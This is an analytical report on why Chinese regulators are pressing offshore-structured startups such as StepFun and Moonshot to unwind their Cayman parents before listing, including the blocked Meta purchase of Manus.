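Employees of a startup with a Cayman parent usually hold options on the parent's shares, which become worthless once the parent closes. The startup usually cancels the option plan and sets up one or more limited partnerships in China to hold shares for the staff. Employees have paid anything from an appraised price to nothing for their new stakes. In one of Han Kun's cases, 89 people signed away unexercised options. The controlling shareholder then gave shares to seven staff partnerships without charge, but only for those still at the company and some new recruits.

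Former employees are harder to deal with. At least 30 former StepFun employees received notices that the company would buy back their options, according to Huxiu's history of the company, *阶跃星辰* (2026). StepFun raised its offer from 49 yuan (about $7) to $10 an option, but the two sides did not agree, and in late November a court was still hearing the case. Whatever prompted the notices, such a dispute is awkward for a company that wants to list, because regulators ask whether former shareholders left willingly and whether anyone disputes who owns the shares.

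Founders also have to bring their foreign-exchange registrations up to date. Under Circular 37, a 2014 rule, Chinese residents must register the offshore companies through which they invest back into China. They cancel the registration when those companies close. Founders who never registered have to do so before the unwinding. Caixin notes that moving the money can expose missing registrations. On 17 April 2026 the CSRC asked the applicants Frontera Therapeutics and Big Pizza about the pricing, taxes and round-trip investment (money that leaves China and comes back as foreign capital) in their red-chip structures.

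The risk grew in July, when a new regulation, Order 837, brought individuals' overseas investments under official supervision. Lawyers at Han Kun (2026) expect regulators and banks to ask first how the money left China. In their view, the order makes past transfers easier to find, though no more illegal than before. A founder who used a friend's currency quota to fund an offshore company may have to explain it years later.

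Finally, the mainland company converts into a joint-stock company. The Company Law also covers companies with foreign shareholders, as a Hong Kong listing document from June 2026 explains, so the conversion itself does not require a foreign fund to exit. The offshore companies close once they are no longer needed.

### Foreign holders whom the negative list bars

All of this requires that foreign investors be allowed to own shares in the Chinese company, and in a VIE they often cannot. If the business falls under the 50% cap on foreign ownership of telecommunications services, foreign funds can move onshore as long as their combined stake stays within the cap. If the business is closed to foreign investors, Conventus Law advises that the company must buy them out or remove them before the restructuring. Han Kun notes that a venture firm with a mainland affiliate able to hold the shares can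 let the affiliate take the stake. The dollar fund still leaves, and its investors do not automatically share in the affiliate's stake.

A startup rarely has enough cash to buy out the departing funds, so it usually brings in new Chinese investors, whose money goes up the chain and out to those funds. In the invented example, barring foreigners altogether would mean finding a Chinese buyer for the dollar fund's 30%, for about $300 million. None of this money would return to the people who paid it, whereas in the ordinary loop most of it does.

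### Moonshot's two registers

Moonshot is a hard case because its onshore and offshore shareholder registers differ so much. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, holds 79% on the onshore register, while the investors behind its first $2.2 billion are on the offshore one. Those investors include Alibaba, Tencent, the venture firm HongShan, the social media company Xiaohongshu and Meituan, and they invested through special-purpose companies, according to Caixin's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026). By September, Moonshot had raised more than $5.5 billion, including over $2 billion in May from backers such as Meituan and the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*.

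If the onshore company is to list, Yang's 79% has to fall to close to his real stake. Suppose, purely for illustration, that his real stake were 30%. If his share fell only because investors subscribed for new shares, the company's registered capital would have to grow by about 163%. By the same calculation, StepFun's 135% increase would give new subscribers about 57%. But some of those subscribers may never have held Cayman shares, because StepFun also completed a funding round of over 5 billion yuan in January and another of almost $2.5 billion in May, as ifeng reported.

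Reports of the plan for Moonshot's foreign investors changed over the year. In May, CnTechPost mentioned a joint venture meant to keep dollar funds such as IDG and 5Y invested, which was probably to be a mainland company with both Chinese and foreign shareholders. In August, the Financial Times reported that Moonshot had sent investors notices with two options, according to a summary on the Russian technology site Ferra (*ИИ-стартап Moonshot AI отложил выход на биржу из-за требований Пекина*, 2026). Foreign investors could set up separate investment companies inside China, or cash out their old stakes and reinvest through new Chinese structures. Moonshot had not made a final decision.

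The second option resembles what the Wall Street Journal described in November. In wallstreet-online's summary, Moonshot buys back the Cayman shares, and the investors can then put the money into the main Chinese company. ifeng's commentary on the same report, *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026), adds that investors may still be able to deal in dollars through entities outside the mainland. That would suit a fund that has to return dollars to its own investors, but the reports do not explain how it would work.

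The buyback cannot be a simple purchase at market value. Moonshot's last private round valued it at about $50 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. Buying back even half of the company would cost $25 billion, more than four times what it has raised. Either the price must be far lower, or the parties must pass the same money around many times or set their debts off against each other. Selling the whole business onshore for $50 billion would also incur about $4.5 billion in tax, at 10% of the gain, if all $5.5 billion the group had raised counted as cost. No report gives the price Moonshot used.

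The reported order is also unusual, since in Han Kun's standard sequence investors pay into China first and the buyback comes later. Buying the investors out first would require the Cayman company to have cash abroad or to borrow it. It could also expose the investors to tax under Bulletin 7 if the Cayman company still controlled the Chinese business at the time. The newspaper summaries may have compressed the steps.

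### Six to twelve months, with a deadline

Caixin and The Decoder both estimate that the process takes six to twelve months, and Caixin adds regulatory reviews to that. Much of this time is spent waiting, because many steps depend on earlier ones. The investors cannot pay until they agree on a price, and it is risky to fix the price before talking to the tax office. The buyback then needs the money from the sale. Han Kun gives a duration only for the filings required if a mainland company has to buy a company abroad. These take at least two to three months, and longer when Beijing is tightening capital controls.

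Companies can save time by unwinding the offshore structure during the listing process, as Moonshot apparently did when it applied to list before it had finished transferring its investors' stakes.

The delay is expensive because many investors hold redemption rights, which let them make the company buy back their shares if it doesn't list by a deadline. The parties agreed on those deadlines when they still expected to list the Cayman company. Eugene Weng, a lawyer at Wintell & Co in Shanghai, told the Financial Times that companies missing them could face huge buybacks or even a change of control. In the invented example, if the dollar fund invested its $120 million four years ago with a right to 8% simple interest, the rate in Kling's agreement, the company would owe it about $158 million after missing the deadline. The company has probably spent the original money on computing power and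 salaries.

These rights also strengthen the investors' bargaining position at the start of the process, because the company needs their consent to unwind and, if the work will run past the deadline, an extension. In return, an investor can ask for concessions such as a better price in the buyback or a larger stake onshore. Caixin expected Moonshot to have to renegotiate exits, redemption terms and options with its backers. Experts cited in The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* (2026) warned that the cost of changing the legal structure could force some companies to give up on listing, which would leave them facing the same redemption claims without the proceeds of an IPO.

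## The regulators' case: transparency, use of proceeds and capital flight

The CSRC explained its pressure on red-chip companies in a short statement to news agencies on 17 March 2026. Earlier that day, Bloomberg Law's *China Clamps Down on Key Route to Hong Kong IPOs After Boom* (2026) reported that regulators were discouraging listing applications from Chinese companies incorporated abroad, though without banning them outright. CNA's *China restricts some overseas-incorporated firms from Hong Kong IPOs* carries the CSRC's answers to questions from Reuters. The CSRC confirmed that some red-chip companies had recently received guidance to unwind. It said that regulators in China and abroad had long scrutinised such companies for their "opaque shareholding structures and relatively high compliance risks". It added that under the 2023 filing rules, the authorities examine the "necessity and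 compliance" of a red-chip structure, particularly whether the company built it after the rules took effect.

Macau Daily Times' *Beijing tightens the IPO gate to Hong Kong* relays a milder version, quoted by Bloomberg. It uses "relatively low ownership transparency" where Reuters uses "opaque", and says that only a "small number" of companies had to dismantle anything. Both are probably translations of the same Chinese text, so readers shouldn't put much weight on the word "opaque".

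According to the Financial Times, the CSRC also said in March that it wanted to curb "low-quality" listings, after American regulators stepped up investigations into accounting fraud and possible share manipulation at small Chinese companies. The other two reported reasons, weak oversight of listing proceeds and capital flight, come from unnamed bankers, lawyers and contacts of officials. Neither appears in the parts of the CSRC's statement that the agencies quoted.

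### Ownership and the quality of listings

The CSRC can question a red-chip group's operating company in Beijing or Shanghai, but it has little direct control over the Cayman company that issues the shares and publishes the accounts. Frank Bi, a partner at the law firm Ashurst, told ION Analytics that the H-share form lets Chinese authorities supervise the listed company itself. Another lawyer thought the policy changed because the authorities could not govern the offshore part of these groups.

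Moonshot had two registers, and an official who read only the mainland one would have learned almost nothing about the investors who financed the company. In a VIE, the mainland register correctly lists the legal owners but is misleading about who holds the economic interest. Conventus Law says regulators increasingly ask whether a company is using a complicated offshore structure to get around limits on foreign investment or rules on exporting data. They can't judge this without knowing who ultimately owns the company.

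The concern about fraud also predates 2026. In its explanatory note to the 2023 filing rules, the CSRC wrote that accounting fraud at some overseas-listed Chinese companies had done serious harm. It named no company there, but Luckin Coffee is an obvious example. Luckin, a Cayman company with its shops in China and its shares on Nasdaq, disclosed in 2020 that staff had invented sales.

These concerns are a good reason to learn more about offshore companies, but a weaker reason to abolish them. The CSRC can already refuse to finish a filing until it has a full list of owners, and its questions to Frontera Therapeutics and Big Pizza in April show that it examines offshore structures. Registration in China does give the regulator more control over a company after it has listed and no longer needs anything from the CSRC, but it doesn't ensure honest accounting.

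The range of companies affected supports the official account. The Financial Times found consumer goods, pharmaceutical and manufacturing companies among them as well as technology firms, which one would expect if the regulators object to the structure itself. Kenny Ng, a strategist at China Everbright Securities International, likewise described the measure as mainly quality control in Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026).

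### What happens to the money

Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the NDRC had prompted the March action because it thought there was too little oversight of how red-chip companies used the money from their listings. The NDRC did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story Khaleej Times carried. The published foreign-exchange rules do contain such a gap in oversight, which makes the claim easier to assess than it would be from anonymous sources alone.

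On 26 December 2025 China's central bank and its foreign-exchange regulator issued a notice on money from overseas listings. According to the People's Bank of China's *PBOC and SAFE Issue Notice on Issues Concerning Capital Management*, companies and shareholders who sell must in principle bring their proceeds back to China. A company that wants to keep funds abroad for investment or lending needs approval before the listing is complete, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). The notice took effect on 1 April 2026.

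The rules on proceeds cover companies registered in China that list directly, according to a summary on the trading platform Webull. They do not cover red chips. Han Kun pointed this out when the authorities published the draft in May 2025. Its table showed red-chip listings as subject to the CSRC's filing rules but not to the rules on proceeds.

An H-share company that raises money in Hong Kong has to bring it back to mainland China or get permission to leave it abroad. The notice does not govern what a Cayman company does with the money it raises there, so the company can leave it in a Hong Kong bank, lend it to a subsidiary in Singapore or send it to the WFOE. The difference may matter even more for founders. A founder who sells H-shares must in principle repatriate the proceeds, while one who sells shares in a Cayman company receives the money abroad and falls outside the notice.

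The concern about listing money is the best-documented part of the regulators' case. As H-share companies face tighter rules on the money they raise, an offshore parent becomes more attractive to anyone who wants to avoid those rules. The draft appeared seven months before Meta announced its purchase of Manus, so the concern predates that deal.

Still, the gap does not explain why companies have to move. The central bank could have extended the notice to red chips, perhaps by making the mainland operating company responsible, as the CSRC does for filings. Han Kun advised companies with offshore parents to watch for such a change. A startup that spends nearly all its money in China, on engineers and computing, has to send most of its listing proceeds there anyway.

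The charge of "capital flight" is less precise. Tian Meng, a lawyer at Dacheng, told Reuters that people had always accused red chips of dodging mainland rules and helping capital to leave. Capital does leave when a Chinese business sends profits to its offshore parent, or when residents fund offshore companies with money they moved out without registering it. But money that a foreign fund pays to a Cayman company in Hong Kong was never on the mainland. If it stays in Hong Kong, no capital has left, though the mainland has missed an inflow, which may well bother the NDRC.

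National statistics do not show how much of this capital flight is due to red chips. The Chinese Manufacturers' Association of Hong Kong points to the "errors and omissions" line in China's balance of payments, which records flows that statisticians cannot account for. The line has been negative in most years since 2015, which the association reads as partly a sign of unreported outflows. That reading is reasonable, but the line also includes false trade invoices, informal money transfers and measurement error. Beijing was also worried about money crossing the border by routes unrelated to where startups register. In May 2026 the CSRC and seven other agencies announced a joint campaign against illegal cross-border securities, futures and fund business (CSRC 2026).

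### From private requests to a cut-off date

A banker told ION Analytics that in 2025 the CSRC had already begun telling red-chip candidates to restructure. If so, that would help explain StepFun's apparently early start. When it began unwinding in autumn 2025, it could have been responding to requests that the public heard about only in March.

The CSRC began to block some red-chip listings in January 2026, according to the Financial Times, but it told Reuters in March that it had let five red-chip companies complete their filings since December. A lawyer told ION that the order to restructure applied both to new filings and to those already under review.

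By June, most investment banks and law firms were telling clients to unwind their offshore structures and list in Hong Kong, according to Eugene Weng of Wintell & Co, who told the Financial Times that whether to dismantle was "no longer in question". Some applicants still sought approval with their Cayman parents in place. Most failed to persuade the CSRC that they needed the structure, which led the regulator to take a harder line, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters.

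On 21 November, Reuters reported stricter guidance to law firms that red-chip companies established after the 2023 rules cannot list abroad until they move their registration to China. In March, whether a structure was newer than the rules had been only one consideration. The guidance is confidential, and the CSRC did not immediately comment.

The rules took effect on 31 March 2023 and apply to the red-chip structures of two of the three startups, StepFun and Moonshot. Both registered their mainland companies in April 2023, although Moonshot usually dates its founding to March. An offshore company cannot control a mainland business that does not exist yet, so both structures must be newer than the rules, even if a founder had registered a Cayman company earlier.

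DeepRoute.ai was founded in 2019 and had raised money from Alibaba by 2021, so its offshore structure is probably older than the rules too. Unless it rebuilt that structure later, the November guidance does not require it to move. It would still have to show that its Cayman parent is necessary, like any other red-chip applicant.

By November, StepFun had probably finished unwinding its offshore structure and Moonshot had nearly finished, so the cut-off changed little for them. It matters more to startups still years from listing, which now know they will have to remove any Cayman parent first.

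### The outbound investment regulations

Meanwhile, Beijing was writing public rules on outbound investment that also reach offshore companies. The State Council's regulations, Order 837, took effect on 1 July 2026. In a published interview, officials of the Justice Ministry, the NDRC and the Commerce Ministry said China had long managed investment abroad mainly through ministry-level rules, which no longer met its needs as geopolitical risks grew.

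The order defines outbound investment broadly. It covers cases where an investor contributes assets or rights, or provides finance or guarantees, and thereby directly or indirectly gains ownership, control, management rights or other interests in a company or assets abroad. The same rules serve as the reference for investments in Hong Kong, so the Hong Kong company in the middle of a typical chain does not avoid them.

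A founder who places a Chinese business under a new Cayman company in return for Cayman shares seems to fit this definition even if no money leaves the country. DLA Piper's *China's evolving cross-border regulatory framework* (2026) stresses that the outflow of funds is not the main test. Morgan Lewis (2026) treats contributing core technology, intellectual property or data to a Cayman or Singapore holding company as a regulated step, whatever happens to the company afterwards.

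Circular 37 is a foreign-exchange rule, whereas Order 837 covers the overseas holding itself. Morrison Foerster's *China's ODI Rules Just Changed* (2026) explains that the order also covers reinvestment of interests acquired earlier, which lets regulators reach structures that founders built years ago. Under a new security review, regulators can examine outbound investments that may affect national security, as well as later sales or transfers of what the investor acquired. A founder's sale of Cayman shares could therefore come under review long after the company was set up.

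None of this prohibits a Cayman parent or a VIE, according to Morrison Foerster, which adds that incorporation abroad no longer protects a transaction from Chinese review.

Lawyers disagree about the size of the fines. Xie, Huang and colleagues at Han Kun put the maximum at 10% of the amount invested, while Morrison Foerster gives a range of 0.1% to 1%, depending on the violation. Morrison Foerster's figure is more specific and seems more likely to be right, but the other penalties matter more to a founder than the fine. The authorities can order an investor to dispose of the shares and can ban further outbound investment for one to three years.

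Much of the detail was still missing in the autumn. Pillsbury notes that Order 837 leaves the treatment of existing offshore holdings to later rules, along with any thresholds and exemptions. On 21 August the NDRC published draft measures to bring its existing rules into line with the order, according to Allen & Gledhill's *China's NDRC seeks public comments on revised Measures* (2026). The draft would extend those rules to individuals and also require annual reports and reports of adverse events. The NDRC explained that some countries were demanding data from Chinese investors or forcing them to sell their stakes, and that better reporting would help the authorities defend these investors, according to Caixin's *China's Draft Outbound Investment Rules Target Individuals, Tighten Oversight* (2026).

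The order cannot have caused the CSRC's requests, which came first. It gives founders who keep a Cayman company more reporting to do and greater legal risk, which makes a Chinese parent look simpler. But if the authorities can see offshore holdings, review their sale and punish their owners, they have less need to make every company unwind its offshore structure before it lists. The regulators have not publicly explained why they need both the order's powers and the unwinding.

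### How close to a ban

The CSRC had some credibility when it denied in March that it had imposed a blanket ban. In December 2021, it had rejected a similar report about a plan to stop VIEs from listing in the United States, in a statement translated in Pekingnology's *Chinese securities regulator responds to new SEC rules on listing in U.S*. The 2023 filing rules then left VIEs a legal way to list.

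Few companies took this route, or at least few completed it. VIEs accounted for 28 of roughly 470 filings, or 6%. Caixin also reported that approval took 475 days for VIEs, against 252 and 190 days for two other groups, presumably red chips with direct ownership and H-share companies. Despite the nominal limit of 20 working days, a VIE company could wait well over a year without being refused, while its investors' redemption deadlines approached.

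Manycore Tech, which makes software for designing and simulating physical spaces, is the last VIE known to have received CSRC approval. The CSRC issued its filing notice in February 2026. When the company began trading in Hong Kong on 17 April, it was still the only VIE the CSRC had approved that year. Its shares rose 144% that day. The approval shows that the CSRC had not banned VIEs by February, but it is little evidence of how the CSRC treated them after the March guidance.

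Reuters' November comparison of approvals for red chips as a whole needs correcting, because its 2025 figure seems to include every foreign market. The version in The Straits Times compared six approvals for Hong Kong so far in 2026 with 50 in 2025. Han Kun figures in ION Analytics show 29 indirect listings for Hong Kong in 2025, 12 for the United States, seven for Taiwan and two for Singapore, which add up to 50. Reuters' own article also supports a lower figure for Hong Kong, since it says that a fifth of the 131 Hong Kong listings approved in 2025, or about 26, involved offshore holding companies.

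| | Approvals in 2025 | Approvals in 2026, to about 20 November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Reuters compared them | 50 (apparently all markets) | 6 (Hong Kong) | 88% |
| Like for like | at most 29 (Hong Kong) | 6 (Hong Kong) | up to 79% |

At most 29 of the listings were red chips, because not every indirect listing is one. About six weeks of the year also remained, and at the same pace the total would reach seven, a fall of about 76%.

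That is still a steep drop, and a weak market does not explain it, since companies raised 84% more in Hong Kong listings in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier. Some of the fall has other causes. Offshore companies' share of Hong Kong approvals had already fallen from 45% in 2024 to 22% in 2025. The CSRC has slowed approvals for many kinds of company since September, and any red chip that agreed to unwind was no longer counted.

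Caixin counted seven red-chip cases between mid-March and mid-April, none of them a VIE, but its summary describes them as accepted applications in one place and approvals in another. If the CSRC had approved all seven for Hong Kong, the total for the year could not be six by November. Either some were for other markets, or the CSRC had only accepted the applications for review. If it had only accepted them, the CSRC would seem much less open to these listings in the spring than the word "approvals" suggests.

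An unnamed lawyer at a leading Beijing firm told the Financial Times that the authorities had asked 70% to 80% of applicants for overseas listings to unwind their red-chip structures. That figure can't apply to all applicants, because most of those bound for Hong Kong are H-share companies with nothing to unwind. As an estimate for red-chip applicants, it fits the fall in approvals fairly well. It is also compatible with the CSRC's "small number" of companies, because more than 530 had applied to list in Hong Kong in March, and most of the red chips among them could still be a small share of the total.

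"Not a ban" was accurate in March, but not very informative. A red chip could still get approval, and a VIE had just received it, but most companies with an offshore parent would probably be told to change their structure. If Reuters' sources are right, the phrase has been inaccurate since November for companies founded after the 2023 rules, which can list abroad but not through a Cayman parent.

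### Guidance that companies cannot read

Companies have had to piece most of this together from phone calls, lawyers' memories and press reports. Zhou Zhimin, a biotechnology investor, complained to Reuters in March that a sudden tightening with so little transparency could damage the confidence of dollar funds. The complaint has some force because the regulator's own main objection to offshore structures is that they are opaque. Without a published text, a company can't tell whether "established" refers to the business, the Cayman company or the control contracts, and it has no wording to cite if the CSRC changes its interpretation.

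The CSRC can act openly when it wants to. In April it gave companies definite information by announcing its first penalty for breaking the 2023 filing rules and the first registration of a US listing in four months (Zhou, 2026, *CSRC reaffirms US listing access, issues first penalty for offshore filing*).

In the regulator's defence, unwritten guidance allows exceptions that a published ban would rule out. Lawyers told the Financial Times that companies can appeal to keep an offshore structure if they have strong commercial reasons beyond easier financing. The exception is narrow, because easier financing is the main reason most startups have a Cayman parent. A company with a legal reason may not be better off. A VIE in a field closed to foreigners can truthfully say that it has no other way to give its foreign investors a stake, but making that case also shows that it is avoiding an ownership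 limit.

The November cut-off removed some uncertainty for young companies. Older ones still have to argue their case, and some have decided not to try. A partner at the Singapore law firm WongPartnership told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that uncertainty over red chips had prompted enquiries to the firm about listing mainland companies directly in Singapore, and that it was already preparing several.

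## The case that the aim is to keep AI technology in China

Some of the lawyers, bankers and reporters who follow these listings think the official reasons leave out the main one, which is that Beijing wants to stop foreigners from buying the technology that Chinese startups develop. They think an offshore parent makes such a purchase too easy. A banker told ION Analytics that the government wants to keep its crucial assets onshore, away from offshore capital holdings. In June, the Financial Times wrote that Beijing was increasingly concerned about strategic technology and sensitive data falling into foreign hands. The main example is the sale of Manus to Meta.

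### Manus leaves China

Manus is an AI agent that does tasks such as market research or coding with little human help, and its maker is known by the same name. Xiao Hong founded the group's first company, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, in April 2022. A second Beijing company followed in 2023 under a Hong Kong parent, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the technology site TMTPost. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., also dates from around 2023, according to a Chinese disputes lawyer's chronology for the legal publisher Chambers. Press reports mention a Cayman company above these, but the lawyer could not verify it in public records. Manus therefore began much like other Chinese startups, with its engineers in China and at least part of the group under an offshore parent.

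The company released the agent in March 2025. Within weeks Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm, led a $75 million investment, and US senator John Cornyn publicly attacked Benchmark for it. In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and most of its China-based employees to Singapore. It also laid off staff in China and reportedly blocked Chinese internet addresses from its website, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). The law firm thinks the company very likely transferred its intellectual property to Singapore too.

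Other startups had left China before Manus. HeyGen, which makes AI video tools, moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles and asked its Chinese investors to sell their stakes to American ones. But Manus was better known, and many people in China were proud of it.

On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The press put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but the companies never confirmed it. A Meta spokesperson said Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would end its services and operations in China, according to Fortune (2025).

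Ten days later, China's commerce ministry said it would work with other departments to assess whether the purchase complied with the rules on export control, technology transfer, outbound investment, data and cross-border mergers. The ministry has not announced a finding on any of these.

In March, the Financial Times reported that Beijing had barred Xiao and another founder, Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, according to Liu's CNN article *China blocks Meta's acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported instead that officials had interviewed two executives and advised them not to leave for the time being, without formally banning them from doing so. It's hard to know how much that difference mattered to the executives. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter.

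### A one-sentence order

On 27 April, the NDRC announced that the office for security review of foreign investment had prohibited the investment and ordered the parties to revoke the deal, according to the English version, Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The announcement is one sentence long and gives no reasons. The order was the first under China's security review rules to require that a completed deal be undone, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

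Those rules, in force since January 2021, require foreign investors to file before they take control of a Chinese business in certain fields, including key technologies and important information technology. Kenneth Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that an investor has control if it owns more than half of the shares, or if it owns less but can materially influence the company's main decisions, staff, finances or technology. The office can take 15 working days to open a review, 30 more for a general review and another 60 for a special one, which it can extend. If it prohibits a deal that has already closed, the parties have to dispose of the shares or assets and return to the situation before the deal. They cannot challenge the decision in court.

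Meta, however, had bought a Singapore company, and the rules cover investment inside China. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* treats whether they apply to the deal as an open question. Beijing might argue that the original company still had a presence in China, or that the technology should never have left. The lawyer writing for Chambers points out that Chinese law defines foreign investment to include "indirect" investment. In the lawyer's reconstruction of the argument, Chinese engineers developed the product in China, the same team took it to Singapore, and Meta then acquired control of what was still the same business. This argument is plausible, but it does not appear in the order.

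Chambers and O'Melveny also cite as evidence the order's reference to the Manus "project", which they take to mean the whole business rather than one company. This seems to read too much into a single word. In Xinhua's translation, the "project" is the acquisition itself, so the word may be routine official language.

The limits of the other legal tools help explain why regulators used a security review. China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export freely had no specific entry for large language models, generative AI or agents, even after its July 2025 update, according to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026). Export and data rules also give regulators no power to reverse a change of ownership, according to O'Melveny. A competition review could have led to a ban, but it would have been slow and the regulator would have had to publish its reasons.

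Withers, however, says Manus's reasoning engine was likely to count as a restricted technology under the catalogue's entry on personalised recommendations, and lists export control among the decisive grounds. This is doubtful, because regulators added the entry in 2020 with recommendation algorithms in mind, and no Chinese authority has publicly said that it applied to Manus.

Meta said the purchase had complied fully with the law and that it expected an appropriate resolution. Meta then did most of what the order required.

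### How far the order went

By 12 June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). In August, some of Manus's former investors, including Tencent and the venture firms ZhenFund and HSG, bought the company back for $2 billion, according to a person close to Manus cited in Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026).

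Meta appears to have got its money back but lost the increase in Manus's value. Reuters' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* cites a June report by The Information that Manus's annualised revenue had grown from $100 million at the time of the purchase to between $400 million and $500 million. In October, Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million, and earlier press reports had put its value at $4 billion. If the $4 billion figure is right, Meta gave up a gain of roughly $1.5 billion to $2 billion, depending on whether that figure includes the new money.

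Separating the data was harder. Manus told users on 11 August that it would delete some of the data generated since its sale to Meta, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026) reported that the company was operating independently again under its founders by 2 September. Nobody outside the two companies can easily check what Meta's engineers learned before then.

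The buyback left Tencent, a Chinese company, as Manus's largest shareholder. Benchmark, an American firm, had held that position before the sale but did not take part in the buyback, and Tencent acquired its former stake.

Manus does not seem to have moved its registration to China. In June it was reportedly considering becoming a joint venture incorporated there so that it could list in Hong Kong, but no later report shows that it did. In October an article by the news agency AFP on Boursorama, *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*, still described the company as based in Singapore. It also reported that both founders had appeared at a product launch there in September, which suggests that any travel limits had ended. Manus was hiring teams to develop products for the Chinese market.

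Beijing therefore reversed the sale of an AI company that was registered abroad, had its headquarters abroad and had moved most of its staff. The reversal came more than seven months after the purchase was announced, and it worked because Meta and the founders co-operated. Morgan Lewis thinks the force of such orders depends on how strong the parties' remaining ties to China are, such as a buyer's suppliers or customers or a founder's family. A buyer and founders with no such ties could perhaps ignore the order.

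### Why an offshore parent makes a sale easier

Supporters of the technology-control view think Beijing would much rather stop a sale beforehand than deal with another one afterward. To illustrate, a hypothetical startup might have all its engineers, code and data in Beijing and a parent company registered in the Cayman Islands.

An American buyer agrees on a price with the startup's shareholders and pays them in dollars outside China. The Cayman company then enters the buyer in its share register. The WFOE in Beijing still has the same Hong Kong shareholder, so no Chinese office has to register a new owner, and the authorities may learn of the sale from the news. The buyer now controls the company that employs the engineers.

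Formally, the buyer should have filed for security review before the deal, because the rules cover indirect investment. But Withers notes that the rules set no specific penalty for failing to file, and that the worst outcome is an order to reverse the deal. Most foreign investors and their advisers therefore saw little benefit in filing. A lawyer told ION Analytics that a red-chip company is less likely to trigger any Chinese procedure before a deal, and that China has difficulty regulating the company meaningfully afterwards.

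If the startup's parent is a Chinese company, the buyer has to acquire shares in that company. The new foreign shareholder must appear in filings with Chinese authorities, limits on foreign ownership apply directly, and payments to Chinese shareholders come under foreign exchange rules. The legal duty to file for security review is the same as in the Cayman case, but officials have several chances to notice the deal and hold it up while the founders still own the company.

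An H-share listing weakens this check somewhat, since foreigners can buy the listed shares from one another in Hong Kong. Zhou notes that security review covers purchases on a stock exchange, but a regulator would still have to notice them. A buyer who wanted control would probably also need the founders' shares, and founders can't sell unlisted shares on the exchange without a CSRC filing.

The mechanism is real, but it fits the CSRC's policy less well than its supporters suggest. The CSRC's leverage depends on companies wanting to list. Founders who plan to sell their company to Meta have no reason to ask the CSRC for anything, and there is no sign that Manus had applied for a listing when it moved to Singapore. A rule that listing candidates must have a Chinese parent would not have stopped Manus's sale to Meta.

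The policy may still prevent some later sales, though only by companies that first chose to prepare for a listing. Most founders do not know years in advance whether they will list or sell. If a company unwinds its offshore structure for a listing and the listing fails, it is left with a Chinese parent and can't sell itself quietly through a Cayman share transfer. To go offshore again it would need a new parent abroad, and the outbound investment rules in Order 837 have covered that step since July.

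### Did the Manus sale cause the change?

The timing is consistent with a link between Meta's purchase of Manus and the CSRC's new stance. Meta announced the purchase at the end of December, and the CSRC began blocking some red-chip listings in January, according to the Financial Times. In the free part of its April article, The Information wrote only that the new stance "follows" the controversy over Manus. The Decoder's summary of that article went further, saying that the purchase had partly triggered the regulator's warning. Neither the summary nor the free part of the article quotes an official who links the purchase to the new stance.

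The NDRC's role in both matters is better evidence. Its security review office issued the Manus order, and bankers and lawyers told the Financial Times that the agency could also block some red-chip listings. Reuters' sources said it had prompted the CSRC's action in March, but they said its motive was concern about weak oversight of money from listings. An agency as large as the NDRC can have several reasons for disliking offshore companies, so we can't tell from its involvement which one mattered most.

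A person briefed on the NDRC's thinking told the Financial Times that the Manus order was strongly intended to stop similar deals, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The person said the order also built leverage before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. These remarks are good evidence that Beijing wanted to prevent more sales like Manus's, but weaker evidence about listings, which the person did not mention in the published remarks.

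The banker who spoke to ION Analytics about crucial assets said, when discussing listings, that regulators had focused on AI, especially data, models and computing, and on biotechnology, especially genes, cells and clinical data. Advisers also suggested that Beijing might want to discourage American funds from investing in strategic sectors. If regulators cared only about the money raised in listings, they would have no reason to single out gene data. But the CSRC has not published a breakdown by industry, so nobody can check whether it asks AI companies to restructure more often than it asks other companies.

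The CSRC reportedly began asking companies to restructure in 2025, and StepFun probably started its own restructuring that autumn. This timing is the strongest evidence against Manus as the cause.

The approval figures may show an earlier slowdown as well. Withers reports that only one red-chip company obtained clearance for a Hong Kong listing in the first quarter of 2026, against about 20 in a comparable period of 2025. At first sight, approvals collapsed just after Meta's announcement. But Hong Kong had at most 29 red-chip approvals in the whole of 2025. If the comparable period was the first quarter, then the CSRC cleared only about nine companies in the other nine months, and most of the fall had happened before anyone had heard of the sale. (The firm does not give its source for the 20, so this is suggestive at best.)

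Restaurants and shops are the other difficulty for this explanation, though the evidence about them varies in quality. The clearest example is Home Original Chicken, which reportedly rushed to dismantle its offshore structure. The CSRC questioned Big Pizza about its own, which is not the same as telling it to move. The hotpot chain BANU and the grocery chain Qdama were waiting for clearance in March, but ION Analytics does not say the regulator had asked either to restructure.

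Even one clear case is a problem for the theory, since a fast-food chain has no technology that Beijing needs to keep from Meta. Perhaps regulators found it simpler to apply one rule to everybody than to define an AI company. But the security review rules already list sensitive fields, and the CSRC could have used that list if technology had been its only concern.

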